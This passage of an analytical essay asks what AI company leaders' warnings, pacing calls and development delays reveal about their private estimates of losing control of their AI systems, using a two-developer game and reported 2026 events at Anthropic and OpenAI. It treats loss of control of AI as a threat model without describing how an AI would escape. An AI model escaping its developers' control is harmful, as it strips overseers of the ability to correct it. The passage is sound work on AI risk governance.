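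Other evidence suggests that development sped up as the warnings grew. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* reports, from Anthropic's own figures, that AI systems with only high-level supervision did 26 per cent of the company's internal AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. Mills's sources also said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones.

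A company can take more precautions and still advance faster than before if its tools have improved enough, so faster progress doesn't prove that developers became less careful. The useful comparison is between the company's actual speed and its speed without the precautions, which the AI Futures Project tries to estimate. It estimates that Anthropic's delay slowed the arrival of dangerous capabilities very little.

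### Why public statements are weak evidence

A company may warn about AI for reasons unrelated to how dangerous it privately thinks AI is. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) takes Anthropic's warning seriously but cautions against letting it become a pretext for entrenching American laboratories. Anthropic had also gone public less than two weeks before Amodei's November essay. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news. One morning's trading can't show why investors bought, but it gives no sign that they considered the delay expensive.

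Reassuring statements can also serve a purpose. Mowshowitz argues that Amodei has to believe careful work can reduce the risks to an acceptable level, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of building frontier AI while setting an example for its rivals. Amodei may still hold that belief sincerely.

Calls for everyone to slow down are especially hard to interpret. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed, within a day, Amodei's first call to pace development, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier. In the two-developer example from the first section, each developer expects a payoff of 60 if both run their safety tests. If both skip them, each expects 60 multiplied by the chance of keeping control. A developer that sees even a 1 per cent chance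 of losing control by skipping the tests therefore prefers a rule that makes both run them. Support for such a rule shows that an executive thinks the danger is above zero, but not whether they put it at 1 per cent or 50 per cent.

### Why behaviour alone can't settle it

Actions are stronger evidence of beliefs than words, but different beliefs can lead to the same action. The two developers skip their tests when both see little danger, but also when both see more danger and neither trusts the other enough. An observer who saw them skip the tests therefore couldn't tell whether they were confident or afraid of a rival.

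Commenters interpreted Anthropic's conduct in both of these ways. One said the company aimed to build AI safely before somebody else built it unsafely, and suggested illustrative odds of about 80 per cent that things go well if Anthropic moves quickly and 60 per cent if another company does. At those odds, even somebody who was very worried would have reason not to stop alone. Amodei rejects that description of the strategy, which he calls a race to the top. He says it means showing that responsible practices are possible so that the rest of the industry adopts them, not rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. He also says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, a view somebody could hold while expecting those states to keep perfect control of their systems.

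Slowing down is just as ambiguous, because a developer can do it without becoming more worried about the danger. The same commenter thought Anthropic might be less worried about Chinese companies catching up, partly because those companies now find it harder to copy American models by training on their output. In the 2013 game with public capabilities, a leader takes more precautions when its lead grows, even if its view of the danger hasn't changed. Another commenter wondered whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural break between training runs.

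What we can infer from a delay also depends on how far it sets the company back. If the six weeks really gave up a large part of Anthropic's lead, the company must either strongly fear losing control or highly value its reputation for safety. If they set it back by only two or three days, even a slightly worried company could accept them. Moving more than 100 specialists to other work is probably harder to explain as a gesture, though it too could reflect a need to protect the company's models from theft, which Amodei gives as one of the two main reasons for the delay.

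OpenAI's delay in September is better evidence that beliefs about control affect behaviour. It followed an event from which the company learned something about its own system but nothing about a rival's position. But the company may have been responding to possible legal trouble or bad publicity, and one case isn't enough to measure how strong the effect is.

Separate estimates from the people who set the pace of AI development would be more informative than another general warning. They could estimate how likely their company is to keep control of its AI if it takes every precaution, how likely if it takes none, and how likely a named rival is to keep control of its own. They would have to record these numbers before deciding whether to slow down, since people can adjust their stated beliefs to fit what they have already done.
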